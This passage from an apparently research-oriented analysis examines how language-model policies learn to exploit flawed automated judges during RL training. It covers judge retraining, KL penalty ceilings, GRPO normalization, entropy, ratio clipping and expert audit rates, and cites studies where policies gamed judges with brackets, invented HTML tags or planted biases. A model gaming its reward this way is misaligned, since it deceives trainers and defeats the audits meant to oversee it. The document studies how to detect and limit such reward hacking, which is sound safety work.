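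The baseline for success is a policy trained on the expert's score for every output. The table shows how much of that policy's improvement each set-up recovered when the judge was fine-tuned on the full assessments. Labels per step is the number of labels for one update divided by the number of steps between updates.

| Policy | Labels before training | Labels per update | Steps between updates | Labels per step | Improvement recovered |
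|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 20,000 | 10,000 | 800 | 12.5 | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9,000 | 4,500 | 500 | 9 | about 80% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3,000 | 1,500 | 500 | 3 | about 80% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 6,000 | 3,000 | 250 | 12 | 100% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 3,000 | 1,500 | 250 | 6 | 100% |

Without retraining, the judges recovered 8% for Qwen3-8B and 39% for Haiku 4.5. The running example's 5.12 audits per step would provide more than enough labels for the updates in the lightest set-up, although collecting the first 3,000 labels would take nearly 600 steps. The interval between updates is the larger problem, because updates every 500 steps would come too late even for an exploit that grows at 0.04 per step.

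The written assessments mattered more than the scores. When Ye and Benton trained the judge on the expert's scores alone, even with as many labels as in the heaviest set-up, the policy began to over-optimize within 200 steps of every update, with the judge's score rising while the expert's fell. A judge trained on the assessments alone did as well as one trained on both. A short explanation of why an output is an exploit may therefore help a learned adjustment more than several bare verdicts.

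Changing only the judge's instructions used fewer labels but achieved less. The expert model wrote grading criteria from ten examples at a time, which recovered about 35% for Qwen3-8B with about 3,000 labels in total. Most of those labels went into choosing criteria and checking for over-optimization. Later revisions added little. Choosing the examples on which judge and expert disagreed most worked no better than choosing at random, whereas targeting helped a lot when audits changed rewards directly. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice.

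*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied four rounds of labelling, retraining and policy training, mostly with eight runs per method. A large reward model provided the labels instead of humans. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 prompts, followed by 6,000 training steps. Over-optimization shrank from round to round, but the gains levelled off after the third, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth.

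Training the judge on the labels from all rounds worked best. Using only the newest labels did worse, and so did using a mixed sample of the same size, which suggests that the number of labels mattered more than their age. Combining judges from different rounds also did worse than pooling the labels, but it came close with larger judges.

*Cooper* (2025) removes the gap between rounds by updating the reward model and the policy together. It relies on rule-based checks that are rarely wrong when they accept an answer, so it suits tasks where such rules exist. The survey by Wang and colleagues reports that models that learn only from rewards they generate themselves often fail to become reliable evaluators, and concludes that human labels are still necessary.

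A better judge does not always repair the policy. Wolf and colleagues got the most robust results by restarting each round from the original policy. When they continued from the latest policy, it over-optimized again in the second round and did not recover in the third or fourth. They attribute this partly to falling entropy, which leaves the policy with few alternatives to reinforce. Starting each round partway between the old and new parameters helped on average, but the worst runs still did not recover. An exploit will therefore probably take longer to decline than the 9 to 14 steps calculated above if the policy already produces little else.

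## What the KL penalty delays and what it caps

Audits can lower an exploit's reward only after a person or program has checked an output. The KL penalty applies to every output from the first steps of training and needs no labels. It lowers the reward of any behaviour that has become more common than in the reference model, whether it is an exploit or a better way to solve the problem.

### Growth toward a ceiling

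Trainers can subtract the penalty from each output's reward. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) gives the resulting reward for PPO as

reward − β × ln(probability under the policy / probability under the reference model)

Suppose the reference model is the starting policy, and training changes only the proportions of exploits and other outputs. When the exploit share has grown from p0 to p, each exploit is p/p0 times as probable as before and loses β ln(p/p0). The other outputs have become less probable, so they gain a little. The difference between the two amounts is β times the rise in the log odds, L − L0. The logistic law therefore becomes

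dL/dt = η [Δ − β(L − L0)]

and its solution is

L(t) = L0 + (Δ/β) (1 − e^(−ηβt))

At the start L equals L0, so the penalty is zero and the exploit grows at the full rate s = ηΔ. Growth then slows steadily and stops once the log odds have risen by Δ/β. The highest odds an exploit can reach are

starting odds × e^(Δ/β)

The table applies this to the running example, with p0 = 0.1% and an unpenalised growth rate of 0.23.

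| β/Δ | Steps to 1% | Steps to 10% | Steps to 50% | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | none |
| 0.1 | 11 | 28 | 51 | 96% |
| 0.2 | 13 | 62 | never | 13% |
| 0.3 | 17 | never | never | 2.7% |

Even the penalty that caps the exploit at 13% delays it from reaching 1% by only three steps. The ceiling is very sensitive to β, since doubling β/Δ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers it from 96% to 13%. A team can't calculate the ceiling for an exploit it hasn't discovered, because it knows neither p0 nor Δ.

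A low starting rate limits an exploit much more with a KL penalty than without one. At β/Δ = 0.2, an exploit that starts ten times rarer levels off at 1.5% instead of 13%. Without a penalty, the lower starting rate would only delay the exploit by 10 steps. The ceiling depends only on the objective, so it is the same if training follows the plain gradient's 1/p0 law, but a rare exploit then takes far longer to approach it.

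GRPO's normalization can remove most of this protection. Suppose the judge accepts only exploits on a prompt, giving them a reward of 1 and all other outputs 0, and β is 0.2. If the trainer only subtracts the group mean, the ceiling is 13%. If it also divides by the standard deviation and adds the penalty afterwards, the exploits' average edge in groups of eight rises from 1 to between about 1.7 and 2.5, which raises the ceiling above 99%.

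### Fewer audits under a ceiling

Audits reduce an exploit's average reward by q(a − c), where a is the judge's reward, c the correction value and q the audit share. With both measures in place, the log odds level off at

L0 + [Δ − q(a − c)] / β

Without a KL penalty, audits have to remove the exploit's whole edge to stop it. With a penalty, they only have to shrink the edge until the ceiling is acceptable. The table shows what it takes to keep an exploit that starts at 0.1% of outputs from exceeding 5%, when the judge gives exploits 1 and other outputs earn 0.2 on average.

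| β | Audit share needed with c = −1 | Correction value needed with 1% audits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | −79 |
| 0.08 | 24% | −47 |
| 0.16 | 8% | −16 |

At β = 0.2 the penalty alone is just about enough. As with audits alone, these figures hold only on average, and luck, clipping and normalization can all weaken large corrections.

The slower growth between 1% and 10% helps the experts more directly. At β/Δ = 0.2 and an audit share of 1%, they can expect their first catch around step 22, when exploits make up 2.3% of outputs, compared with 4.5% around step 17 without a penalty. Before exploits reach 10% of outputs, the experts can expect about 14 catches at β/Δ = 0.2, compared with 3.8 at β/Δ = 0.1 and 2.3 without a penalty.

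The penalty also makes late verdicts less harmful. If an expert needs 10 steps to check an exploit that was selected when its share was 4.5%, the share grows to 32% during the check without a penalty, but only to 6.7% at β/Δ = 0.2. A KL penalty therefore works fairly well with a slow expert, provided that β is large enough that growth is already slowing when the expert starts reading.

### The same limit on honest improvement

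The ceiling formula applies to any behaviour with a reward edge, so the penalty favours behaviours that were already common. If the starting policy uses a correct method in 0.1% of its answers, and the method earns the same edge as the exploit, β/Δ = 0.2 also limits the method to 13%. A method that starts at 30% can still reach 98%.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) gives the general result that the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each output's starting probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. An exploit and a correct answer with the same reward therefore keep their starting ratio. Suppose 20% of the starting policy's outputs are correct and 0.1% are exploits, the judge gives both a reward of 1 and failures 0, and β = 0.16. The best policy then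 produces about 99% correct answers and 0.5% exploits. On a prompt where the starting policy produces no correct answers but still 0.1% exploits, the best policy produces 34% exploits.

On the first prompt, competition from correct answers is the main limit on exploits, which under the logistic law would end at 0.5% even without a penalty. On the second prompt, exploits would take over completely without one. The penalty's ceiling on exploits is therefore most useful on hard prompts, where the penalty also most suppresses rare correct solutions.

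Ackermann and colleagues measured both effects on GSM8K, which contains school maths problems. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 with a version of GRPO that only subtracts the group mean. In some runs, a rule checked the final answer. In others, a small language model that could see the correct answer scored the solution from 1 to 5. All runs also rewarded correct formatting. The table shows accuracy on test problems.

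| Policy | Source of the reward | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | rule | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| 0.5 billion parameters | language model | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | rule | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | language model | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

With the rule, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by eight points and barely lowered the larger model's. With the language-model judge, it raised the smaller model's score by a few points and kept the larger model from collapsing. Without a penalty, policies trained against this judge learned to exploit it with unnecessary brackets and invented HTML tags.

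The results for the smaller model are averages of three runs, while those for the larger one appear to come from single runs. Ackermann and colleagues used β = 0.05 and did not tune it for this task, so a different value might have reduced performance less or limited exploits more.

The ceiling formula doesn't easily explain the rescue of the larger model. The trainer rescaled the judge's scores to run from 0 to 2. At β = 0.05, if an exploit scores one point higher than honest answers, its odds can grow by a factor of e^20, or nearly 500 million. Either the exploit's advantage was much smaller than that, or the exploit was extremely rare at first, or the penalty mainly slowed its growth for the length of the run. Ackermann and colleagues tracked scores and accuracy rather than the share of answers that used the exploit, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

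### Why some recipes leave the penalty out

GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, two open models from 2025, were trained without a KL penalty on tasks with rule-based rewards. According to Ackermann and colleagues, developers drop the penalty because it slows training, may not improve the result, and keeps the policy close to a starting model they want to move beyond. The developers of Kimi K2, another open model from 2025, kept the penalty to stabilise training.

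The case for leaving out the KL penalty is reasonable when the reward is hard to fool, and the smaller model's eight lost points support it. It doesn't apply to an automated judge with systematic errors, because without a penalty or audits, nothing in the objective stops an exploit with a positive edge from growing.

But a KL penalty doesn't guarantee a useful limit on exploitation. Wang and colleagues describe the objective in their CHERRL experiments as KL-regularised, and the policy still learned to exploit six of the eight planted biases. At β = 0.05, their usual bonus of 0.5 would let the odds of the rewarded feature grow 22,000-fold if the feature didn't reduce quality.

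### How little divergence an exploit needs

Some trainers adjust β during the run to hold the KL divergence near a target. This limits an exploit only if the target is small. When exploits grow from p0 to p and nothing else changes, the divergence is

p ln(p/p0) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p0))

Raising an exploit from 0.1% of outputs to 10% takes a KL divergence of 0.37 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), and raising it to half takes 2.8. Raising it to 100% takes ln(1/p0), or 6.9 nats, where p0 is the starting share, so a target of 7 nats would allow every output to contain the exploit. Generating about 2,700 answers from the starting model and keeping the one with the highest score also produces a divergence of 6.9 nats.

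The comparison uses a formula from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the best-known early study of how far a policy can safely optimize a flawed reward. They trained GPT-3 models with PPO. A "gold" reward model with six billion parameters stood in for human judgement, and smaller reward models trained on its preferences supplied the reward. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, it followed

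gold score = d (A − B ln d)

where A and B depend on the reward model, among other things.

Gao and colleagues found that varying the KL penalty did not change the gold score at a given divergence. The penalty made the policy settle sooner, which they compare to early stopping. At equal divergence, it also raised the score the policy was training on, without a matching rise in the gold score. They warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to training settings. They also point out that a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially within a small KL budget, as the exploit in the running example does.

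A newer test suggests that the KL penalty can help beyond what early stopping achieves. Ackermann and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 to follow instructions, using a reward model trained on GPT-4.1 Nano's preferences. They stopped every run early based on its win rate during training, then used GPT-4.1 Nano to compare the answers with reference answers. With β tuned for each size, the penalty raised the three models' win rates from 12.8% to 16.9%, from 21.7% to 27.6%, and from 44.2% to 52.8%. This may not conflict with Gao and colleagues' result, because they compared policies at equal divergence and the newer test did not.

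### Judges with extreme errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the judge's score as true quality plus error. It proves that no KL limit above zero is strict enough when the error has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

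The proof raises the probability of very high scores by a small amount. Suppose the starting policy produces scores above t with probability t^(−3), so one output in a billion scores above 1,000. A new policy produces such outputs one time in a thousand and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score rises by more than 1, and its KL divergence from the starting policy is about 0.013 nats. If it instead produces scores above a million one time in a million, the average still rises by more than 1, but the divergence is only about 0.00003 nats. Multiplying the boosted probability by a large enough constant raises the average by any desired amount, and increasing t still brings the divergence toward zero.

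If true quality has a light tail, nearly all of that gain must come from error. Policies can then have arbitrarily high scores with almost no divergence from the starting model and no more true quality than it had. But when the probability of a score above t falls exponentially, as e^(−t), the same construction with a threshold of 1,000 requires about one nat of divergence, and raising the threshold further doesn't reduce that amount.

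The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. The theorem also requires scores without an upper limit. A judge that returns 0 or 1 can't make unbounded errors, so the ceiling formula describes the worst case for a single exploit. GRPO also offers some protection against an unbounded reward model, because dividing by the standard deviation limits every advantage, however extreme the score.

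To test whether real reward models have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of texts with two open reward models. Most of the score distributions looked light-tailed, and one, for random strings of tokens, was ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. The starting model would almost never write the best string they found, so using it in 1% of outputs would add about 13 nats of KL divergence while raising the average score by less than 0.03. The exploit in the running example gives the policy far more score per nat, since it gets the whole edge for 6.9 nats.

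If the judge's error has light tails and is independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, the best policy under a KL penalty reaches arbitrarily high quality as β goes to zero. But exploits violate the independence assumption, because the judge's error is large where quality is poor. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall even though open reward models seem to have light tails.

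### Moving the reference model

Some teams periodically replace the reference model with the current policy to keep the penalty from dominating the reward. Each reset also returns the penalty on existing exploits to zero. At β/Δ = 0.2, an exploit that has levelled off at 13% can grow to 96% after a reset, the same ceiling as with half the penalty and no reset. Ackermann and colleagues derive the general rule that k rounds of training, each run until it settles, lead to the same best policy as a single round with a penalty of β/k.

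Yet resets improved results in some of their experiments. On a summarization task with a gold reward model, GRPO with resets every 200 steps raised a one-billion-parameter model's win rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%. Two of the other three models gained 8 and 16 points, and the strongest model gained nothing. Neither a lower β nor a β that decreased on the schedule the rule implies did as well. On the instruction-following task, resets did slightly better than an ordinary penalty for the smallest model and worse for the other two.

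Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gains to what happens between resets. When training continues after the reward has stopped rising, the policy drifts to a region where small parameter changes barely affect the reward, and there the reward model's preferences agree better with the gold model's. This explanation concerns a reward model's many small errors, and the drift wouldn't remove an exploit with a lasting reward advantage. If a reset takes place while an exploit makes up 2% of outputs and β/Δ = 0.2, the exploit's new ceiling is 75%. A team could guard against this by pausing before each reset to audit 149 random outputs, which would probably reveal an exploit present in 2% of them.

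### Penalizing steep rewards instead

Gradient regularization directly steers training toward the same flat regions. The trainer maximizes the mean reward minus γ times the squared length of its gradient, which penalizes parameters where a small change alters the reward sharply. In practice, the trainer computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it, computes the gradient again and uses the difference to correct the update. Each update takes about two and a half times as long, but this adds little to total training time because generating the answers takes much longer.

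In the GSM8K runs with the language-model judge, gradient regularization without a KL penalty reached 41.0% accuracy for the smaller model and 67.8% for the larger, compared with 24.2% and 55.5% under the KL penalty. With the rule-based reward, it reached 56.2% and 75.7%, better than training without any penalty. It also had the highest win rate at all three model sizes on the instruction-following task. Some of its lead over the KL penalty may come from its higher learning rate.

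The method's theory assumes continuous actions, but language models output discrete tokens. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that a judge may have flat regions where it is wrong, and the method could then steer the policy toward an exploit. An exploit that the judge always accepts might create such a region once the policy produces little else, because small parameter changes would then hardly change the reward.

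In the simple model with two behaviours, the slope of the mean reward with respect to the log odds is p(1 − p)Δ. This slope is close to zero while exploits are rare, so penalizing it barely slows their early growth, much as with the KL penalty. The slope penalty slows the exploit more at first as it spreads, but this effect falls to zero when the exploit reaches half of all outputs, and after that the penalty speeds the exploit up. If real training behaves similarly, the method would still need audits that catch the exploit well before that point.

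## How entropy and exploration help both sides

A policy learns only from the outputs it samples. When its entropy is high, it samples rare behaviours more often. These may include exploits that have not yet earned a reward and honest answers that the policy has almost stopped giving. Exploration therefore makes the first rewarded exploit happen sooner, but it also preserves the honest answers that training needs once experts have corrected the reward.

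Raising the sampling temperature makes a rare exploit appear more often, and it does the same for honest attempts when those are rare. The trainer divides the logits by a temperature T before applying the softmax, so a value above 1 spreads the probabilities out. Suppose a single token decides between two options, an exploit and an honest attempt. Raising T from 1 to 1.3 raises the odds to the power of 1/1.3. An exploit with a probability of 0.1% at T = 1 then appears in 0.49% of samples, about five times as often. If the exploit instead has a probability of 99.9%, the honest attempt rises from 0.1% to 0.49%.

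### Recovery after an exploit takes over

Suppose the exploit in the running example has reached 99.9% of outputs when the experts correct the reward of every copy. If the correction changes the reward edge from +Δ to −Δ, the log odds fall by 0.23 per step under the logistic law. The share returns to 50% after 30 steps, the same number it took to rise from 0.1% to 50%. Under the 1/p0 law, the rise and the return each take about 1,100 steps.

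With GRPO, the return depends on groups that contain something other than the exploit. In groups of 16, the probability of this is

1 − 0.999^16 = 1.6%

The example's 512 outputs form 32 groups of 16, so a useful group appears about once every two steps. Contrast is just as rare early in the exploit's growth, because when exploits make up 0.1% of outputs, only 1.6% of groups contain one.

Audits can create reward differences within the other groups, but these are of limited help. If an expert catches one of 16 exploits, that output gets an advantage of −3.75 and the others get +0.25 each. Advantages within a group always add up to zero, so if all 16 outputs are a lone "{", the updates cancel exactly. If the outputs differ, the update moves probability from the version the expert caught to the versions the expert didn't catch, and honest answers gain nothing.

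Replacing the group mean with a fixed baseline would stop the cancellation. But the factor 1 − P in Li's formula is 0.001 for the exploit and 0.999 for an honest answer, so one honest sample moves the logits about 1,000 times as far as one exploit sample with the same advantage.

The correction value also matters more here than during the rise. If corrected exploits earn the same as failures, an honest output creates contrast only when it succeeds. With a success rate of 20%, that happens in 0.3% of groups, or about once every ten steps. If the correction value is below the failure reward, as the reflected value is, every honest output creates contrast, including those that fail.

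Moya and colleagues point out that the expected reward depends only on how many outputs the judge accepts, so without any correction, nothing starts to move the policy back from the exploit.

Losing alternative outputs seems to be a problem in practice. A rival exploit dropped out of one of Lyu and colleagues' runs, and some policies in Wolf and colleagues' experiments did not recover. Reloading an earlier checkpoint avoids the problem by restoring the lost outputs directly.

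Another remedy is to discard groups in which the judge accepts every output or rejects every output. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used training recipe from ByteDance and academic partners, keeps sampling until every group in the batch contains both accepted and rejected outputs. At an exploit share of 99.9% and with a working correction, the trainer would have to generate about 63 groups for each one it keeps, but every update would have contrast to learn from. The same filter can also speed up the exploit's early growth, because on prompts where the judge accepts nothing but a rare exploit, it keeps only the groups that contain one. Prompts on which honest attempts sometimes succeed would dilute this effect.

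### Why entropy falls during training

Entropy often falls quickly even without an exploit, which researchers call entropy collapse. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models on maths and programming. Over 2,400 updates, an average of 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200. They fitted the relation between the two with

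accuracy = b − a e^H

where H is the average entropy per token and the constants a and b depend on the model and the data. As H approaches zero, accuracy approaches b − a. Fitted to the first 36 steps of a run, the formula predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with a typical error of about one percentage point.

Cui and colleagues chose tasks with checkable answers to avoid reward hacking, so their formula describes real accuracy. With a flawed judge, the same fall in entropy could instead accompany a rise in exploits that the judge accepts. Cui and colleagues warn that other models and training methods have shown different patterns.

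Their explanation is that training usually reinforces what the policy already tends to do. For natural-gradient updates, they give the change in entropy per step as approximately

−η × covariance(log probability, advantage)

Entropy falls when likely outputs score well and rises when unlikely ones do. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared a formula for this effect with saved checkpoints from 11 runs. The formula predicted the direction of change in 42 of 44 intervals, with a median error of 12.7% in the size of the change.

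The covariance was smaller on hard problems, where the likely answers are often wrong, so entropy should last longer there. Hard problems are also where a lone accepted exploit gets the largest advantage.

Entropy does not reliably reveal exploits. In the model with two behaviours, entropy rises as an exploit spreads until the exploit makes up half of the outputs, then falls. But the "{" exploit always produces the same text, while honest solutions vary, so its spread can lower the entropy of whole outputs from the start, as honest learning does.

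*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) disputes that entropy determines performance. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on rewards assigned by coin flip. Entropy fell when they used clipping to limit the size of each update and rose when they removed the limit, yet accuracy improved in some runs of both kinds. On harder competition problems, the same model's accuracy fluctuated without a clear trend. The covariance formula predicts constant entropy under random rewards because it leaves out clipping and smaller second-order effects.

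Their results make it hard to treat entropy as the cause of good or bad performance, though they do not refute the formula for ordinary rewards. Recovery depends on whether the policy's remaining variety includes honest answers, which a single entropy value cannot show. For example, a policy that spreads its probability over a thousand versions of an exploit may have fairly high entropy.

Entropy collapse may also make it harder to choose which outputs to audit. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) links more severe collapse to worse calibration, meaning the model's confidence matches its accuracy less closely. Auditing the outputs the policy seems unsure about would then be a less reliable way to find errors.

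### What an entropy bonus favours

An entropy bonus adds α times the policy's entropy to the training objective. This has the same effect as a KL penalty with a uniform reference model, which gives every possible output the same probability. The bonus favours whichever class contains more possible outputs, whether that class is honest outputs or exploits.

Suppose a prompt has 10 correct answers and 1,000 other strings that the judge wrongly accepts, all with a reward of 1. The policy that maximizes reward plus the entropy bonus gives all 1,010 strings equal probability, so 99% of accepted outputs are exploits. In the earlier example, with a KL penalty toward an ordinary reference model, only 0.5% were. If the only string the judge wrongly accepted were a lone "{", correct answers would outnumber exploits 10 to 1, and most accepted outputs would be correct.

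When both classes contain equally many outputs, the bonus pulls the exploit share toward 50%:

dL/dt = η (Δ − αL)

When the exploit makes up 0.1% of outputs, L is −6.9 and the entropy bonus adds 6.9α to the exploit's edge. With Δ = 0.8 and α = 0.05, the exploit in the running example reaches half of all outputs after 25 steps, instead of the 30 it takes without the bonus. If a correction then reverses the edge, the exploit also takes 25 steps to fall from 99.9% of outputs to half.

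In practice, the entropy bonus is hard to tune. Cui and colleagues found that coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 barely affected entropy, while 0.01 made it explode. A coefficient of 0.005 kept entropy stable but gave no better accuracy than other methods. The explosion is plausible because the bonus pulls the model toward choosing uniformly among all possible strings, and nearly all of those are nonsense. A KL penalty toward the reference model also stabilised entropy in their tests, but it lowered accuracy.

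Two methods that restrict the small fraction of tokens contributing most to the covariance were more successful. Clip-Cov leaves some of these tokens out of the update, and KL-Cov penalizes changes in their probability. The table gives average scores on seven maths tests.

| Method | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

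With a flawed judge, KL-Cov would probably slow an exploit only once it was common, when its tokens are both likely and well rewarded. That would help preserve honest alternatives. But an unlikely token with a very negative advantage also has a high covariance, and a caught exploit often contains one. The method could therefore weaken the penalty from an audit while the exploit is still rare.

### Ratio clipping as a speed limit

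Chen and colleagues switched off the clipping used in PPO and GRPO, which applies to the ratio between a token's new probability and its probability when the policy generated the batch. This differs from the gradient clipping described earlier, which limits the size of the whole update. Under PPO and GRPO clipping, a token stops contributing to the gradient if its advantage is positive and its ratio exceeds 1 + ε, or if its advantage is negative and its ratio falls below 1 − ε.

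With the usual clipping range of ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% can rise to about 1.2% in one batch. A token at 90% has a nominal limit of 108%, so clipping never restricts its rise. *DAPO* uses this example to argue that clipping holds back rare tokens most, and raises the upper ε to 0.28. If one token decides whether an output is an exploit, that token needs at least 35 batches to grow from 0.1% to 50% under the old limit, and at least 26 under the new one. The exploit in the running example grows by about 26% per step while it is rare, slightly faster than the old limit allows but within the new one.

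The looser upper limit helps a rare honest answer after an exploit has taken over exactly as much as it helps a rare exploit beforehand. *DAPO* keeps the lower limit at 0.2 because a larger value could push some tokens' probabilities to zero and reduce variety. So when the clip works as intended, even a very large penalty removes only about a fifth of a token's probability per batch.

The clip often has no effect. If the trainer makes only one update per batch, every ratio equals 1 when it computes the gradient, so the clip doesn't limit even an oversized step. *DAPO* makes 16 updates per batch, so later updates can reach the limit. The clip also applies to each token separately. If an exploit depends on five distinctive tokens, the probability of each can rise by 20%, which makes the whole pattern about 2.5 times as likely. The clip covers only sampled tokens, so an exploit learned on one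 prompt can spread through the shared parameters to prompts where it has not yet appeared.

According to Chen and colleagues, clipping usually affects less than 1% of tokens in GRPO training, and it never affected more than 0.2% in their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. These averages are weak evidence about the token that decides an exploit, because clipped tokens tend to be rare. The observed growth rates are more informative. Lyu and colleagues used *DAPO*'s limits of 0.2 and 0.28, and the braces in their runs grew by roughly 0.04 per step. The upper limit would have allowed about 0.25, so clipping probably did not determine how fast they grew.

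In *DAPO*, the looser limit kept entropy higher, and adding it to the recipe raised the score on a maths competition from 36 to 38. Cui and colleagues found gains of 0.2 and 1.4 points over GRPO for their two model sizes, but saw instability later in training. These experiments used rule-based rewards and did not measure exploits.

### Comparing the settings

The table shows the expected effect of raising each setting while experts audit a fixed number of outputs per step.

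| Setting | First exploit | Growth | Catches | Recovery | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling temperature | sooner | faster while rare | more while rare | faster | derived |
| Outputs per prompt | sooner | faster | no direct change | faster | earlier onset measured, rest derived |
| Learning rate | little direct effect | faster | fewer before a given share | faster | effect on onset measured, rest derived |
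| Entropy bonus | sooner if it favours the exploit's class | faster in the same case | more in the same case | faster if it favours honest outputs | derived |

The measurements come from Deng and colleagues' programming runs, in which the number of prompts stayed fixed as the outputs per prompt increased. A step with 64 outputs per prompt therefore contained four times as many outputs in total as one with 16, which may partly explain the earlier onset.

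Recovery may depend more on the total number of outputs per step than on group size. At an exploit share of 99.9%, 6.2% of groups of 64 contain at least one output that isn't an exploit, compared with 1.6% of groups of 16. But if the total stays at 512 outputs, there are only eight groups of 64 instead of 32 groups of 16, so such a mixed group still appears about every two steps. The larger group size does roughly double the advantage of a lone honest output, if the exploits earn less than it does.

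Of the four, only the learning rate clearly gives the auditors an advantage when lowered. Halving it halves the exploit's growth per step, while the experts read as many outputs as before. In the running example, the first expected catch comes at a share of 2.3% instead of 4.5%. But honest learning and recovery also take twice as many steps.

Temperature also has a slower effect, through training, on the policy's entropy. *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) states a theorem that, under REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, training on samples drawn at a temperature above 1 tends to raise entropy relative to ordinary sampling, and a temperature below 1 tends to lower it. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) reports that rare solutions coincided with high entropy during training. This supports the link between entropy and discovery,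 but the rare solutions were not exploits.

No published experiments from 2026 seem to vary entropy and measure exploitation. Deng and colleagues' 325 runs all used a temperature of 0.7, which would make a one-token exploit with a probability of 0.1% about 19 times rarer in the samples. They also used top-p sampling at 0.95, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach 95% of the probability. If a single token determines whether the response is honest or an exploit, and the exploit's token has reached 99.9%, this setting removes the honest alternative, and drawing more samples will not recover it.

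A team can use a higher temperature for audits than for training. For example, it could train at T = 1 and generate extra outputs at T = 1.3 for the experts alone. In the one-token example, an exploit with a 0.1% probability at T = 1 would appear five times as often in the extra outputs, while the trainer would reward it no more often than before. The extra outputs would also contain more ordinary mistakes, so the experts would have to check whether a suspicious pattern also appears at the training temperature.
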